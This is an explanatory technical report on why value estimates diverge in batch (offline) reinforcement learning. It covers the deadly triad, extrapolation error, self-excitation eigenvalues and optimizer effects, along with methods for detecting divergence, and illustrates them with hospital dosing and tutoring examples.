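# Diverging value estimates in batch reinforcement learning as a warning sign, and why stable ones matter in medicine and teaching

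## What is a value estimate, and why does batch learning depend on it?

Batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a fixed set of records, without trying any decisions out while it learns. The records might cover several years of treatment on a hospital ward, or the exercises a tutoring program set and the answers pupils gave. Many of the algorithms learn a value estimate for each possible decision, which is a prediction of how much reward will follow from it, and then prefer the decision with the highest estimate. During training, an estimate can climb far above any reward the task could give, which is a warning sign.

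### A dose every four hours

Take a ward that gives patients a drug to hold up their blood pressure and reconsiders the dose every four hours. Each time, the staff look at the chart: blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results, the current dose. In reinforcement learning this is the state, s. The dose they set for the next four hours is the action, a. Four hours later there is a new state, s′, and a reward, r, which is a number that the designer of the system has chosen to express how well things went. Here the reward is 1 if the next blood pressure reading lies in the target range and 0 if it does not. (Whether that is a good measure of a patient's health is a separate question, and not a small one.)

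A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. The staff's habits amount to a policy, called the behaviour policy because their decisions produced the records. Each entry in the records, called a transition, holds the state, the action, the reward and the next state. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) works from sets of these four-part entries.

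One good reading is worth little if the patient collapses the next morning, so the aim is a high total over the whole stay. The return is that total, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that it keeps the sum finite when the task has no fixed end, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and that it favours rewards that come soon. When γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting can also be read as a chance of 1 − γ that everything stops at the next step. The horizon is then about 100 steps when γ is 0.99, which on this ward is 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. When γ is 0.9, the horizon is 40 hours.

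### The Q-value and how a program learns it

The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. In the ward example, it is the average discounted total that follows if the nurse raises this patient's dose now and the policy makes every later decision. It is an average because two patients with the same chart can fare differently.

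Any return is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step onwards. The same therefore holds for Q-values, and this gives the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

E stands for the average over what might happen next, and π(s′) is the action that the policy takes in the next state. For the best possible policy, the action in the next state is simply the one with the highest Q-value:

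Q⋆(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q⋆(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over all actions a′

Murphy calls that highest-valued action the greedy action. Anyone who knows Q⋆ can act well just by looking up the Q-values for the current chart and choosing the action with the largest one. They don't need a model of how the drug works in the body.

Nobody knows Q⋆ at the start, of course. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan set out in a 1992 paper, begins with arbitrary estimates and corrects them one transition at a time. Suppose that the staff raised the dose for a patient with low blood pressure, and that the pressure was in range four hours later, so the reward is 1. The current estimate for raising the dose in the first state is 40. In the new state, the estimates are 42 for lowering the dose, 50 for holding it and 46 for raising it again. The update then goes as follows:

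- The target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5.
- The old estimate of 40 falls short of the target by 10.5.
- With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to 41.05.

Only 1 of the 50.5 in that target came from the patient. The other 49.5, or 98 per cent, is an earlier estimate of 50 with a discount applied. That 50 is the estimate for holding the dose, and the update is the same whatever the staff did at that point, even if they lowered it.

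### Bootstrapping, and what it buys

Bootstrapping means training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate, as in the sum above. An alternative, called Monte Carlo estimation, is to wait until the patient leaves the ward, add up the discounted rewards and train the estimate towards that total. This method cannot diverge in the way that bootstrapping can, though Murphy adds that it is often much less efficient. A further drawback for batch learning is that the total depends on what the staff did for the rest of the stay, so without further correction the estimate predicts the return of the staff's policy and not of a new one.

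Bootstrapping passes information backwards from state to state. Murphy illustrates this with a corridor of three squares, a reward of 1 at the far end, a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. After the first run, the estimate for stepping forward from the last square is 1. After the second run, the estimate for the square before it is 0.9, and after the third, the estimate for the first square is 0.81. All three estimates are correct.

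The same mechanism can join pieces of different patients' histories. Suppose one patient went from a dangerous state to a middling one after a first dose, then got worse after a poor second dose, while another patient started in the middling state and recovered. Neither record shows a path from the dangerous state to recovery, but bootstrapping can still link the two records. The second patient's good outcome raises the estimated value of the middling state, which in turn raises the estimated value of the first patient's first dose.

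Batch learning relies heavily on value estimates, largely because a program that is to do better than its records needs some way to rank actions by their long-run consequences. The usual way is a bootstrapped Q-value. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to get a policy from records, needs no value estimates. It trains a program to predict what the staff would have done, which assumes that the staff were worth copying. Basic policy-gradient methods improve a policy directly from the returns it receives, so somebody has to run the policy. Some newer methods can do without a learned value estimate by training a model to generate actions that fit a desired return.

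When a program keeps a table with a separate entry for every pair of state and action, its value estimates are guaranteed to converge to the right values under certain conditions. If the program has an exact model of how the environment responds and recomputes every entry from the Bellman equation for the best policy, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ at 0.99, the error halves within about 69 passes. Q-learning, which works from samples, also reaches the right values if the learning rate decays properly and the program visits every pair infinitely often. A fixed set of records can meet that last condition only if it covers every pair, because replaying recorded doses never produces a visit to a dose that nobody gave.

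### Networks, frozen targets and actors

There are too many possible combinations of blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory results to list in a table, so modern systems use a neural network. The network takes a patient's chart and outputs a Q-value for each dose, even for charts that are not in the records. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target, using small random samples of transitions.

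This creates a difficulty that a table does not have. Because the target comes from the same network, every adjustment to the estimate for one chart can also shift the targets for others. Murphy describes the network as "chasing its own tail". The deep Q-network (DQN), published by Mnih and colleagues in 2015, learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. It computes its targets with a second, frozen copy of the network, called the target network, which is refreshed after a fixed number of steps. A common variant instead blends a small fraction of the current parameters into the copy at every step. If the copy keeps a typical 99.9 per cent of its old parameters each time, it takes nearly 700 steps to move halfway towards a changed network. Fitted Q iteration, the method of Ernst and colleagues, keeps the targets fixed for longer, fitting a whole new Q-function to one set of targets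 before recomputing them. Both methods slow the feedback but do not remove it, because the targets eventually reflect whatever the network has learned, including its errors.

With three options, a program can compare three Q-values and pick the largest. But an infusion pump can deliver any rate within a range, and searching the whole range at every update is impractical. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor takes the patient's chart as input and outputs a single dose. The actor's only source of information about good doses is the critic. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate for its dose, so if a slightly higher dose has a slightly higher estimate, the actor's output increases. The critic's own target in turn uses the dose that the actor would give in the next state. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without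 Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) describes this arrangement for Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a widely used actor-critic algorithm.

### Where the data come from

Everything so far applies to reinforcement learning in general. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish three settings by how the program gets its data.

| Setting | Source of the data | What can correct an estimate that is too high |
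|---|---|---|
| Online learning | The current policy acts, and the program learns from the result | The policy takes the overrated action, and the disappointing result lowers the estimate |
| Learning from a growing buffer | A store of transitions from all policies so far, to which each new policy adds | The same, once the new transitions enter the store |
| Batch learning | One set of records from a behaviour policy, complete before training starts | Only what the records already contain |

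Algorithms such as DQN and DDPG are off-policy, which means that they can learn from actions that another policy chose. They may still not work unchanged on a fixed set of records. As Fujimoto and colleagues point out, most such algorithms were developed for the middle setting, where fresh data keep arriving. The last column of the table matters because an online learner that overestimates an action can try it and correct the estimate. A batch learner cannot test its estimates this way, so extrapolation error, the error in estimates for actions that the records do not cover, can persist.

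In this report, "batch" always means a single fixed set of data. Some authors use the word for learning in rounds, with new data after each round, so the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids it. *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) studies learning in rounds, where a fixed policy gathers a batch of data, the program may then update the policy, and the next round begins.

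Hospitals and schools mostly fall in the last row. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) names education and healthcare among the fields where learning from static records appeals most. The reason, according to Levine and colleagues, is that gathering new data is expensive in both fields and also dangerous in healthcare.

Online learners explore, often by picking a random action some fixed share of the time. If that share is one in ten and each patient on the ward needs six dosing decisions a day, each patient would get a random dose about every 40 hours. In a school, one badly chosen exercise does little harm, but a pupil has only one year in the fourth grade, and it may take months to tell whether a teaching policy worked. Learning in carefully supervised rounds is conceivable in both places, but the first round still needs a policy, and the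 existing records are the obvious source for it.

### The return and the estimate are different quantities

To measure a policy's return, researchers run the policy, record the rewards and add them up with their discounts. The average over many runs shows how good the policy is. A value estimate is a network's prediction of that average, which the network can produce even if nobody has ever run the policy. In a simulator, researchers can get both. Fujimoto and colleagues, who trained DDPG on records from a simulated hopping robot, plot the learned estimates against the returns that the policy actually earned.

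The ward's records contain returns only for the staff's policy. The new policy has a value estimate, but its return hasn't been measured. Measuring it would require letting the policy control patients' treatment. The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's return from old records and has problems of its own.

There is one check on the estimate that requires no patients at all. Let R be the largest reward that a single step can give. No return can be greater than the one from collecting R at every step for ever:

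R + γR + γ²R + … = R(1 + γ + γ² + …)

If S is the sum in brackets, multiplying it by γ removes only the leading 1, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). The value ceiling is therefore R/(1 − γ), which is 100 when rewards are at most 1 and the discount is 0.99.

Shorter tasks have lower ceilings. If every stay on the ward lasted three days, there would be 18 decisions, and the largest possible return would be R(1 − γ¹⁸)/(1 − γ), or about 16.5. The estimate of 50 in the example above would be too high to be correct. If the only reward were a 1 for leaving the ward alive, the ceiling would be 1. The same reasoning gives a floor, which is 0 when rewards are 0 or 1.

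An estimate above the ceiling must be wrong, whatever the policy or patient. Estimates below the ceiling can also be wrong. For example, an estimate of 60 is possible, but it is useless if the policy would really earn 20.

The Bellman equation alone does not push estimates above their true limit. Suppose every estimate in a table were 150 and the true limit were 100. The next target could be at most 1 + 0.99 × 150 = 149.5, so the excess would shrink from 50 to 49.5 and keep shrinking with every pass. If estimates keep growing, something else must be causing the growth.

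## Why do value estimates run away when the data are fixed?

A neural network uses the same parameters for all charts and doses, so an update for one patient's dose also changes the estimates for doses that nobody gave. If those estimates appear in the targets, an update can move a target further than it moves the prediction.

### Two states and one weight

The simplest case has two states, A and B, and one weight, w. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published it in 1997, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it to explain divergence in larger systems. State A leads to state B, and every reward is 0, so the true value of both states is 0. The program estimates the value of A as w and the value of B as 2w. Setting w to 0 would make both estimates correct.

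Suppose that w starts at 1, the discount is 0.99 and the program updates only state A:

- The estimate for A is 1, and the target is 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98.
- The estimate is 0.98 too low, so with a step size of 0.1 the update raises w to 1.098.
- The estimate for B is now 2.196, which makes the next target 2.17.

The gap was 0.98 before the update and is 1.08 after it. In general the gap is 2γw − w, or (2γ − 1)w, so with a step size of α each update multiplies w by

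1 + α(2γ − 1)

Here each update multiplies w by 1.098. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 2.5 after 10 updates and about 11,500 after 100, even though the data contain no rewards. If it starts at −1, it falls to about −11,500 after 100 updates. The estimates diverge for any discount above one half, at a speed that depends on the discount.

Updates at B would help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a version in which B leads back to itself, so an update there compares an estimate of 2w with a target of 1.98w and pulls w down. This pull is only 0.04w, against a push of 0.98w from A, so it takes about 25 updates at B to cancel one at A. A program that learns from its own path through the states easily gets those updates, because it passes through A once and then stays in B. But if a program draws A and B equally often from a fixed set of records, w diverges at any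 discount above 5/6.

In batch learning, the new policy may prefer a dose that the staff never gave. The estimated value of that dose goes into the training targets, and no record can correct it.

### The deadly triad

The example combines three conditions that Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad. The first is function approximation, which uses a formula or network with adjustable parameters in place of a table. The example is a small case of this because both states share a parameter. The second is bootstrapping, because the target contains another estimate. The third is off-policy learning, because the program updates A and B in different proportions from those in which the policy would visit them.

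Removing any one of the three ingredients stops w from diverging. If A and B have their own table entries, an update at A has no effect on B. If the program uses Monte Carlo targets, the target is the actual return of 0, and each update multiplies w by 0.9. If it learns on-policy, the corrections at B outweigh the updates at A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that any two of the ingredients are safe together. Its example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that bootstrapped and used a network but learned from its own games. For linear estimates, which are weighted sums of fixed features, Murphy cites a guarantee that on-policy learning converges.

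Runaway value estimates are older than deep learning. In 1995, Baird built a six-state task in which five outer states all lead to one inner state. When the program samples all the states equally often, the weights grow without bound, even though, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the example has no deep network.

Using less bootstrapping helps, but it can take many steps. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that linear estimates converge if the target sums enough actual rewards before adding an estimate. In the two-state example, using n steps of real rewards changes the gap to (2γⁿ − 1)w. With a discount of 0.99, the gap becomes negative at n = 69, which would be eleven and a half days of treatment on the ward. As with Monte Carlo targets, the rewards over those days would reflect the staff's decisions.

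Freezing the targets only slows the growth. Suppose a target network holds the target for A at 1.98 until training has fitted it completely. Then w goes from 1 to 1.98 by the first refresh and to 3.92 by the second. Fitted Q iteration has the same problem. With equal numbers of records for A and B, the best least-squares fit multiplies w by 1.19 in every round. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) stresses that the method can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a simple class of functions that contains the right answer.

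Even so, having all three ingredients does not guarantee divergence. DQN has them, and van Hasselt and colleagues found that its estimates often passed the value ceiling on Atari games but never grew without limit. They also added a second trainable number, u, to the two-state example, so that the estimates became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values first shot up, as before, and then came back to 0. The triad lists conditions under which estimates can run away, but we can't use it to tell whether they will for a particular network and set of records.

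### Errors where the records are thin

In batch learning, a particular kind of mistake gets into the targets. Fujimoto and colleagues define extrapolation error as the error that comes from a mismatch between the data and the states and actions that the current policy would actually visit. It enters when the policy's choice in the next state is one that the records rarely or never contain. They give three causes:

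- **Absent data.** Nobody with a similar chart received the dose, so its estimate depends on whatever the network happens to output there, and can be arbitrarily bad.
- **Model bias.** A few recorded outcomes stand in for the true odds. If three of the four patients who got a dose improved, the program treats the chance of improvement as 75 per cent, even if it is really 50.
- **Training mismatch.** Training counts each error as often as it occurs in the records. A network can fit the staff's usual doses closely and still be poor on the doses that the new policy chooses. Giving those doses more weight does not help if there are no records of them.

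In a table, the error has an exact formula. Let p(s′) be the true probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and let p_B(s′) be the share of the matching records in which that happened. Q_B is the value worked out from the records, and ε is the true value minus Q_B. For a policy that takes one action in each state,

ε(s, a) = Σ [p(s′) − p_B(s′)] × [r + γ Q_B(s′, π(s′))] + γ Σ p(s′) ε(s′, π(s′))

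with both sums over all possible next states. The first sum is the new error from getting the odds wrong at this step, weighted by how much each outcome seems to be worth. The second is the error already present in the next states, discounted once.

For the dose that seemed to help three patients in four, suppose the reward plus the discounted later value is 60 if the patient improves and 40 if not. The first sum is then −0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = −5, so the estimate is 5 too high. If the estimates in the next states are already 10 too high on average, the error grows by 9.9 to 14.9.

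Long horizons make this much worse. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Frictional Q-Learning*, note that the known bound on the error grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so moving the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound a hundred times larger. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the values in the first sum can be that large, and the other because errors add up over the horizon. Kim and Lee regard the bound as too loose to be of much use in long tasks, which seems right, but it still suggests that errors grow with the horizon.

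They also argue that the error depends on the direction in which a policy departs from the records. If staff nearly always raise fluids together with the drug, raising both somewhat is a smaller departure than raising the drug alone. They assume that recorded actions lie near a smooth surface and that the error grows fastest at right angles to it. This is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with friction and on idealised geometry.

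None of this is enough to make the estimates diverge. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning from a fixed batch, with estimates stored in a table, converges to the optimal values for a substitute task built from the records. In that task, the probabilities match the recorded frequencies, and an unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that action's initial estimate. The resulting values are finite, though they may be badly wrong for the real task.

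### How a maximum turns noise into overestimation

Extrapolation errors can make value estimates too high or too low. The estimates in the targets are mostly too high, because the program picks the action with the highest estimate, and a high estimate is often the result of an upward error.

Suppose that three doses are all really worth 50, and that each estimate is 5 too high or 5 too low with equal chance, independently of the others. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the three averages 53.75, because it is 55 unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. The excess grows with the spread of the errors, so if they are 20 instead of 5, the average rises to 65. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021) derive the general result in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum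 is at least the maximum of the averages.

That spread is widest for out-of-distribution actions, so they are the most likely to get the highest estimates. An actor network has the same effect without comparing actions one by one, because training adjusts it towards actions with high critic estimates.

Fakoor and colleagues describe what happens next as a vicious cycle. The overestimated value of a dose that nobody gave supplies the target for a dose that somebody did give. Training raises the estimate for the recorded dose to match. Because the network generalises, the estimates for unrecorded doses rise too, which raises the next targets. The estimates therefore become too high even where records are plentiful.

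An online learner usually breaks the cycle by trying the overrated action, which a batch learner cannot do. Fujimoto and colleagues add that the error can even be useful online, since it leads the program to explore where it has little data. But according to *A Tutorial* (2025), over-extrapolation in online algorithms can also make the value network's parameters explode and leave the network less able to learn.

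Noise in the maximum can push estimates above the value ceiling, but a fixed amount of noise cannot make them grow without limit. If it made every target too high by 3.75 before discounting, the estimates would settle about 371 too high (0.99 × 3.75 / 0.01). For them to keep growing, the error added at each update has to grow as the estimates rise. The vicious cycle could cause this, depending on how strongly the network ties its estimates for recorded doses to those for unrecorded ones.

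### Self-excitation

In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) measure the link between a prediction and its target. In a process they call self-excitation, an update raises the prediction for a recorded action, generalisation raises the target even more, and the larger gap between them leads to a larger update.

They use the neural tangent kernel. The gradient at an input x (a state together with an action) lists how fast the network's output at x changes as each parameter increases. The kernel k(x, y) multiplies the gradients at x and y entry by entry and adds up the products. A small training step on x moves the output at x in proportion to k(x, x), and the output at y in proportion to k(y, x). For the two states above, the gradients are 1 and 2, so k(A, A) is 1 and k(B, A) is 2.

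With a single transition, the condition for growth is easy to state. Let x be the recorded state and action, and x* the next state with the action that the policy would take there. The gap between prediction and target widens if

γ k(x*, x) > k(x, x)

For A and B this condition is 2γ > 1, as before. The ward example is less artificial. In the update worked through earlier, the estimate for a dose rose from 40 to 41.05, towards a target of 50.5. In a table the target would stay at 50.5, so the gap would shrink from 10.5 to 9.45. Now suppose that in a network the estimate for the next step moves one and a half times as far as the estimate for the dose. It rises from 50 to 51.575, which raises the target to 52.06, and the gap grows to 11.01.

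A real data set has many transitions, each of which affects all the others. Yue and colleagues collect these effects in a matrix:

A = γ G(X*, X) − G(X, X)

G(X, X) contains the kernel between every two recorded inputs. G(X*, X) contains the kernel between each next input, with the policy's action, and each recorded one. If u is the list of gaps for all transitions, one small step with learning rate η turns u into u + ηAu. Some patterns of gaps keep their shape under A and only change in size, and the number that gives the change is an eigenvalue of A. A pattern with a positive eigenvalue λ grows by a factor of 1 + ηλ at each step. The largest eigenvalue is the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. The estimates diverge if it is positive. (When eigenvalues are complex numbers, the real part decides.)

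One would expect an update to have its largest effect nearby. Yue and colleagues looked at a network with two inputs and 10,000 hidden units, made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. They took a reference point at (0.1, 0.2) and found that a small change there went with a change about 4.5 times as large at the distant point (4, 4). Far from the centre such a network is close to a straight-line function, so a slight tilt near the middle makes a big difference at the edge. (Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, removes most of this effect.)

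In the runs by Yue and colleagues that diverged, the policies' chosen actions moved to the edge of the allowed range. In a hospital, that might mean running an infusion pump at its highest rate, whatever the patient's blood pressure. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) builds on this work and separates actions that lie between recorded ones from actions beyond their outer limits, where the data don't show how values change. It argues that value estimates beyond those limits should stay below the best estimate within them.

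Complete histories offer some protection against runaway estimates. If the records also include what happened after the next state, training updates an estimate in that state too, which helps in the same way as the extra updates at B in the small example. Yue and colleagues make this point about data sets of scattered transitions and mention healthcare, where complete patient histories are often impossible to get. The protection is partial because the next record contains the dose the staff gave, while the target may use the estimate for a different dose.

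### Predicting the collapse

Yue and colleagues tested the theory on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for simulated robots. When they raised the discount factor, SEEM increased and divergence became more common, as the theory predicted, because the discount factor multiplies the part of the matrix that feeds growth. They counted a run as diverging when its estimates passed a million, and a positive SEEM distinguished these runs from the rest. Within a run, the estimates stayed steady until SEEM rose to a large positive value, after which they grew rapidly.

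The second test was more demanding. With a constant matrix the gap would grow exponentially, which is fast but never infinite. In a real network, larger parameters also mean larger gradients, and larger gradients strengthen the kernel. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the rate of growth is then proportional to the square of the gap. It follows that one divided by the gap falls in a straight line, and when the line reaches zero the gap is infinite. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of a training run:

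1/gap ≈ 0.87 − 0.00144 × step

They predicted a collapse at step 605 and kept training. At that step, the estimates and parameters stopped being valid numbers. The fitted line puts the gap at only about 4.5 at step 450 and 6.7 at step 500, so they made the forecast while the numbers still looked modest, though it required 50 steps of a run that was already diverging.

Most practitioners use Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step by running averages of its past gradients and their squares. This keeps the steps roughly the same size even when the gradients explode, so the theory predicts that the parameters grow linearly with training time. The output of a network with L layers is roughly a product of L sets of weights, so the estimates should grow as the L-th power of training time. Yue and colleagues used three layers and found cubic growth, which means that doubling the training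 time makes the estimates eight times as large.

These predictions are unusually exact for deep learning and are strong evidence that the mechanism is real, but the conditions were simpler than in practice. The analysis leaves out both the constraints that keep a policy close to the records and the slowly moving average that most actor-critic methods use for their targets. It also assumes tiny learning rates and applies only once training has reached a steady state, in which the policy's actions stop changing and the kernel keeps a fixed direction. Yue and colleagues saw this state in all their environments but say they do not know why it exists.

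Standard theory guarantees a constant kernel only for infinitely wide networks. Some later work simply adopts that assumption, including *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses it to bound how much values can differ near recorded actions. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) argues that the usual assumptions don't match how people commonly train reinforcement learning systems. The case for SEEM therefore rests more on its successful predictions than on its proofs.

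### Does the optimizer cause it?

The accounts so far fit together well, but they differ on which part matters most. Extrapolation error explains how a bad value gets into a target, the maximum explains why it tends to be too high, and self-excitation explains how overestimation can lead to further overestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues emphasise missing data, while Yue and colleagues emphasise the way the network generalises, and later work adds the optimizer as a further cause.

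Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied online learning in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, but one of their experiments included a period of batch learning. They collected 1,000 random samples from a simulated task in which a finger spins an object, then made up to 100,000 updates without new data. The value estimates grew enormously, even for the recorded actions. A penalty for straying from those actions greatly reduced the growth but did not stop it, which supports the idea that unseen actions trigger it. Their algorithm already used the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard guard against overestimation from the maximum, so this bias is unlikely to be the whole cause.

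Hussing and colleagues then changed only the optimizer. With plain gradient descent plus momentum, the divergence almost disappeared. RMSProp, which keeps Adam's scaling by squared gradients but doesn't average the gradients themselves, produced more divergence than Adam. They conclude that the scaling is probably the cause, but call the evidence preliminary. The result also depended on using a smoother type of network unit, since plain gradient descent with ReLUs led to divergence in the actor.

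This need not conflict with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose value estimates blew up completely under plain gradient descent but grew only cubically under Adam. Those results describe how fast estimates grow once they have begun to diverge. An optimizer could make divergence more likely to start and still slow its later stages.

In *AdamO*, Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) work out how the start of divergence could depend on the optimizer. They keep the form of the matrix A but multiply each parameter's contribution to the kernel by Adam's scaling for that parameter. In a small example with a discount of 0.99, the gradient is (1, 1) at the recorded input x and (2, 0) at the next input x*. Without scaling, k(x, x) and k(x*, x) are both 2, and the gap shrinks because 0.99 × 2 is less than 2. If other transitions have left large gradients on the second parameter, Adam might scale the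 first parameter by 2 and the second by 0.5. Then k(x, x) is 2.5 and k(x*, x) is 4, so the gap grows even though the network and the data are the same.

This revises the earlier theory, in which the sign of the same unscaled eigenvalue determines whether the value estimates diverge, both for Adam and for plain gradient descent. Qiao and colleagues also include Adam's memory of past steps, which gives a larger matrix, and prove that the gaps shrink to zero if and only if every eigenvalue of that matrix has a magnitude below 1. The proof holds for a simplified version of training in which the targets' actions, the gradients and the scaling have stopped changing, much like the steady state in the earlier work.

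The measurements agree with the theory. On a small set of human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, training with Adam collapsed as the leading eigenvalue of the scaled version of A became positive, and the eigenvalue reached about 10¹⁶. The collapse came close to the boundary the theory predicts. This is better evidence than the eigenvalue's size, which proves little because exploding parameters inflate the kernel and the eigenvalue with it. A modified optimizer that keeps the weight matrices closer to orthogonal held the eigenvalue near zero.

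*Less is More* (2026), by some of the same researchers, offers a competing explanation. It traces the instability to the part of the gap's variance that depends on how gradients at recorded inputs vary together with gradients at the next inputs. Both explanations involve a link between recorded inputs and the inputs in the targets, but this one concerns variation across samples, whereas SEEM concerns the average push of an update.

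Going back to plain gradient descent does not seem to solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues tested two algorithms on nine sets of simulated walking and running data, scored so that 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. One averaged 17.8 with plain gradient descent and 29.6 with Adam, and the other averaged 37.7 and 47.3, respectively. Scores alone cannot show whether the estimates diverged or training was too slow. Hussing and colleagues warn that value estimates can take prohibitively long to converge without a modern optimizer. Qiao and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their own method, where very small steps would make stability easier to control but take too much computing time.

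## How is divergence measured?

Researchers have to examine a policy's value estimates directly to tell whether they diverged, because a policy can score badly for many other reasons. Some methods need only the network and the recorded data, while others need a simulator in which to run the policy.

### The average estimate

The simplest method is to plot the average Q-value against the number of training steps. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, did this for nine Atari games. They averaged over 5,000 minibatches of 32 transitions and over three training runs with different random seeds. (The seed is a number that fixes chance elements of training, such as the network's starting parameters.)

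The choice of action to average over matters because the value estimate may be sensible for the dose the staff gave but absurd for the dose the policy prefers, and the targets use the estimate for the preferred dose. The open-source batch reinforcement learning library d3rlpy averages the estimates for the policy's own choice in every recorded state.

Value estimates can rise without diverging. They usually start near zero, so if a policy is worth 40, the average has to climb to about 40. The climb can be slow, and until it levels off it can look much like divergence. Suppose every reward is 1, the discount is 0.99 and the program recomputes its targets in rounds. The estimate is 1 after the first round, 1.99 after the second and only about 63 after 100 rounds, while the correct value is 100.

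An average can also hide a few extreme estimates. If 99 per cent of the estimates are 20 and the rest are 1,000, the average is 29.8, which looks harmless on a task where no true value can exceed 100.

### Ceilings and floors

The largest estimate is a better guide to extremes. In their online experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues recorded the largest absolute Q-value at regular intervals. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, true values had to lie between −100 and 100. They tried 336 settings on 57 Atari games, three times each, and in 61 per cent of the runs with basic Q-learning, estimates left that range at some point. Estimates often passed a million and later came back below 100, so a single check at the end of training would have missed these cases.

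An average can hide a few extreme value estimates, and a single unusual patient chart can determine the maximum. The share of estimates outside the range of possible returns is therefore worth reporting too.

The general ceiling of 1/(1 − γ) is often far too generous. Suppose that every stay on the ward lasts exactly 18 decisions and that the only reward is a 1 at the end, for a patient who leaves alive. The reward comes with the 18th decision, which is 17 steps after the first, so in the first state it is worth at most

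0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84

Even a policy that saved every patient would be worth less than 0.95 in that state, so an estimate of 0.95 must be wrong, although it is below 1 and could pass for a 95 per cent chance of survival. From the 13th decision onwards the same estimate is possible, because the reward is at most five steps away and the discounted value of survival is therefore at least 0.99⁵, or about 0.951.

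Setting a ceiling this tight requires knowing the task well. If some patients could go home after six decisions, the ceiling in the first state would rise to 0.951, and an estimate of 0.95 would become possible. With a reward of 1 for each reading in the target range, the ceiling falls from 16.5 with 18 decisions left to 2.97 with three left, so an estimate of 10 is reasonable on the first day but impossible in the last 12 hours.

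Estimates can also diverge downwards. In the Atari benchmark by Fujimoto and colleagues, this happened to KL-Control, an algorithm that penalises departures from the recorded behaviour and uses the lowest of several estimates in its targets. Its estimates stayed stable in only two of the nine games. An upper limit cannot detect this kind of divergence, so the check also needs a lower limit.

Taking absolute values, as van Hasselt and colleagues did, works when the range of possible values is symmetric around 0. On the ward, where the lowest possible value is 0, an estimate of −30 is impossible, but its absolute value is well below 100. If the designer of the 18-decision task added a reward of −1 for a death, which can happen at any time, the possible range in the first state would run from −1 to 0.84. An estimate of −0.95 would then be possible, but 0.95 would not.

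The limits must also match the rewards the network trains on. Multiplying all rewards by 10 before training, for example, multiplies the upper limit by 10. KL-Control halved the game rewards and added a term for how likely the recorded action was, so its limits differ from DQN's.

### Thresholds and overflow

Some researchers simply choose a very large number and count a run as diverging when its estimates pass it. The threshold of a million that Yue and colleagues used sorts finished runs with little room for dispute. It is no use as an early warning, because on a task with a ceiling of 100 the estimates would already be 10,000 times too high. (SEEM, the eigenvalue described above, can give a warning sooner.)

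The crudest test is to check whether the calculations overflow. A computer's number format has a largest value, and calculations that exceed it produce infinity or "not a number" (NaN). One of the runs by Yue and colleagues ended this way under plain gradient descent. Van Hasselt and colleagues never saw a NaN, even in the runs where value estimates passed a million.

The absence of NaNs is weak evidence of stability, especially with Adam. If estimates grow with the cube of training time and reach a million after 100,000 steps, they reach a billion after a million steps. A billion is ten million times the ceiling, but it produces no NaN because it is still a valid floating-point number.

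### Comparing estimates with actual returns

None of these checks can detect a wrong estimate that lies inside the possible range. To detect such errors, researchers need a simulator, where they can run the policy from the same state and action and compare the estimate with the average return. The estimate minus that average approximates the value error, the difference between the estimate and the true value.

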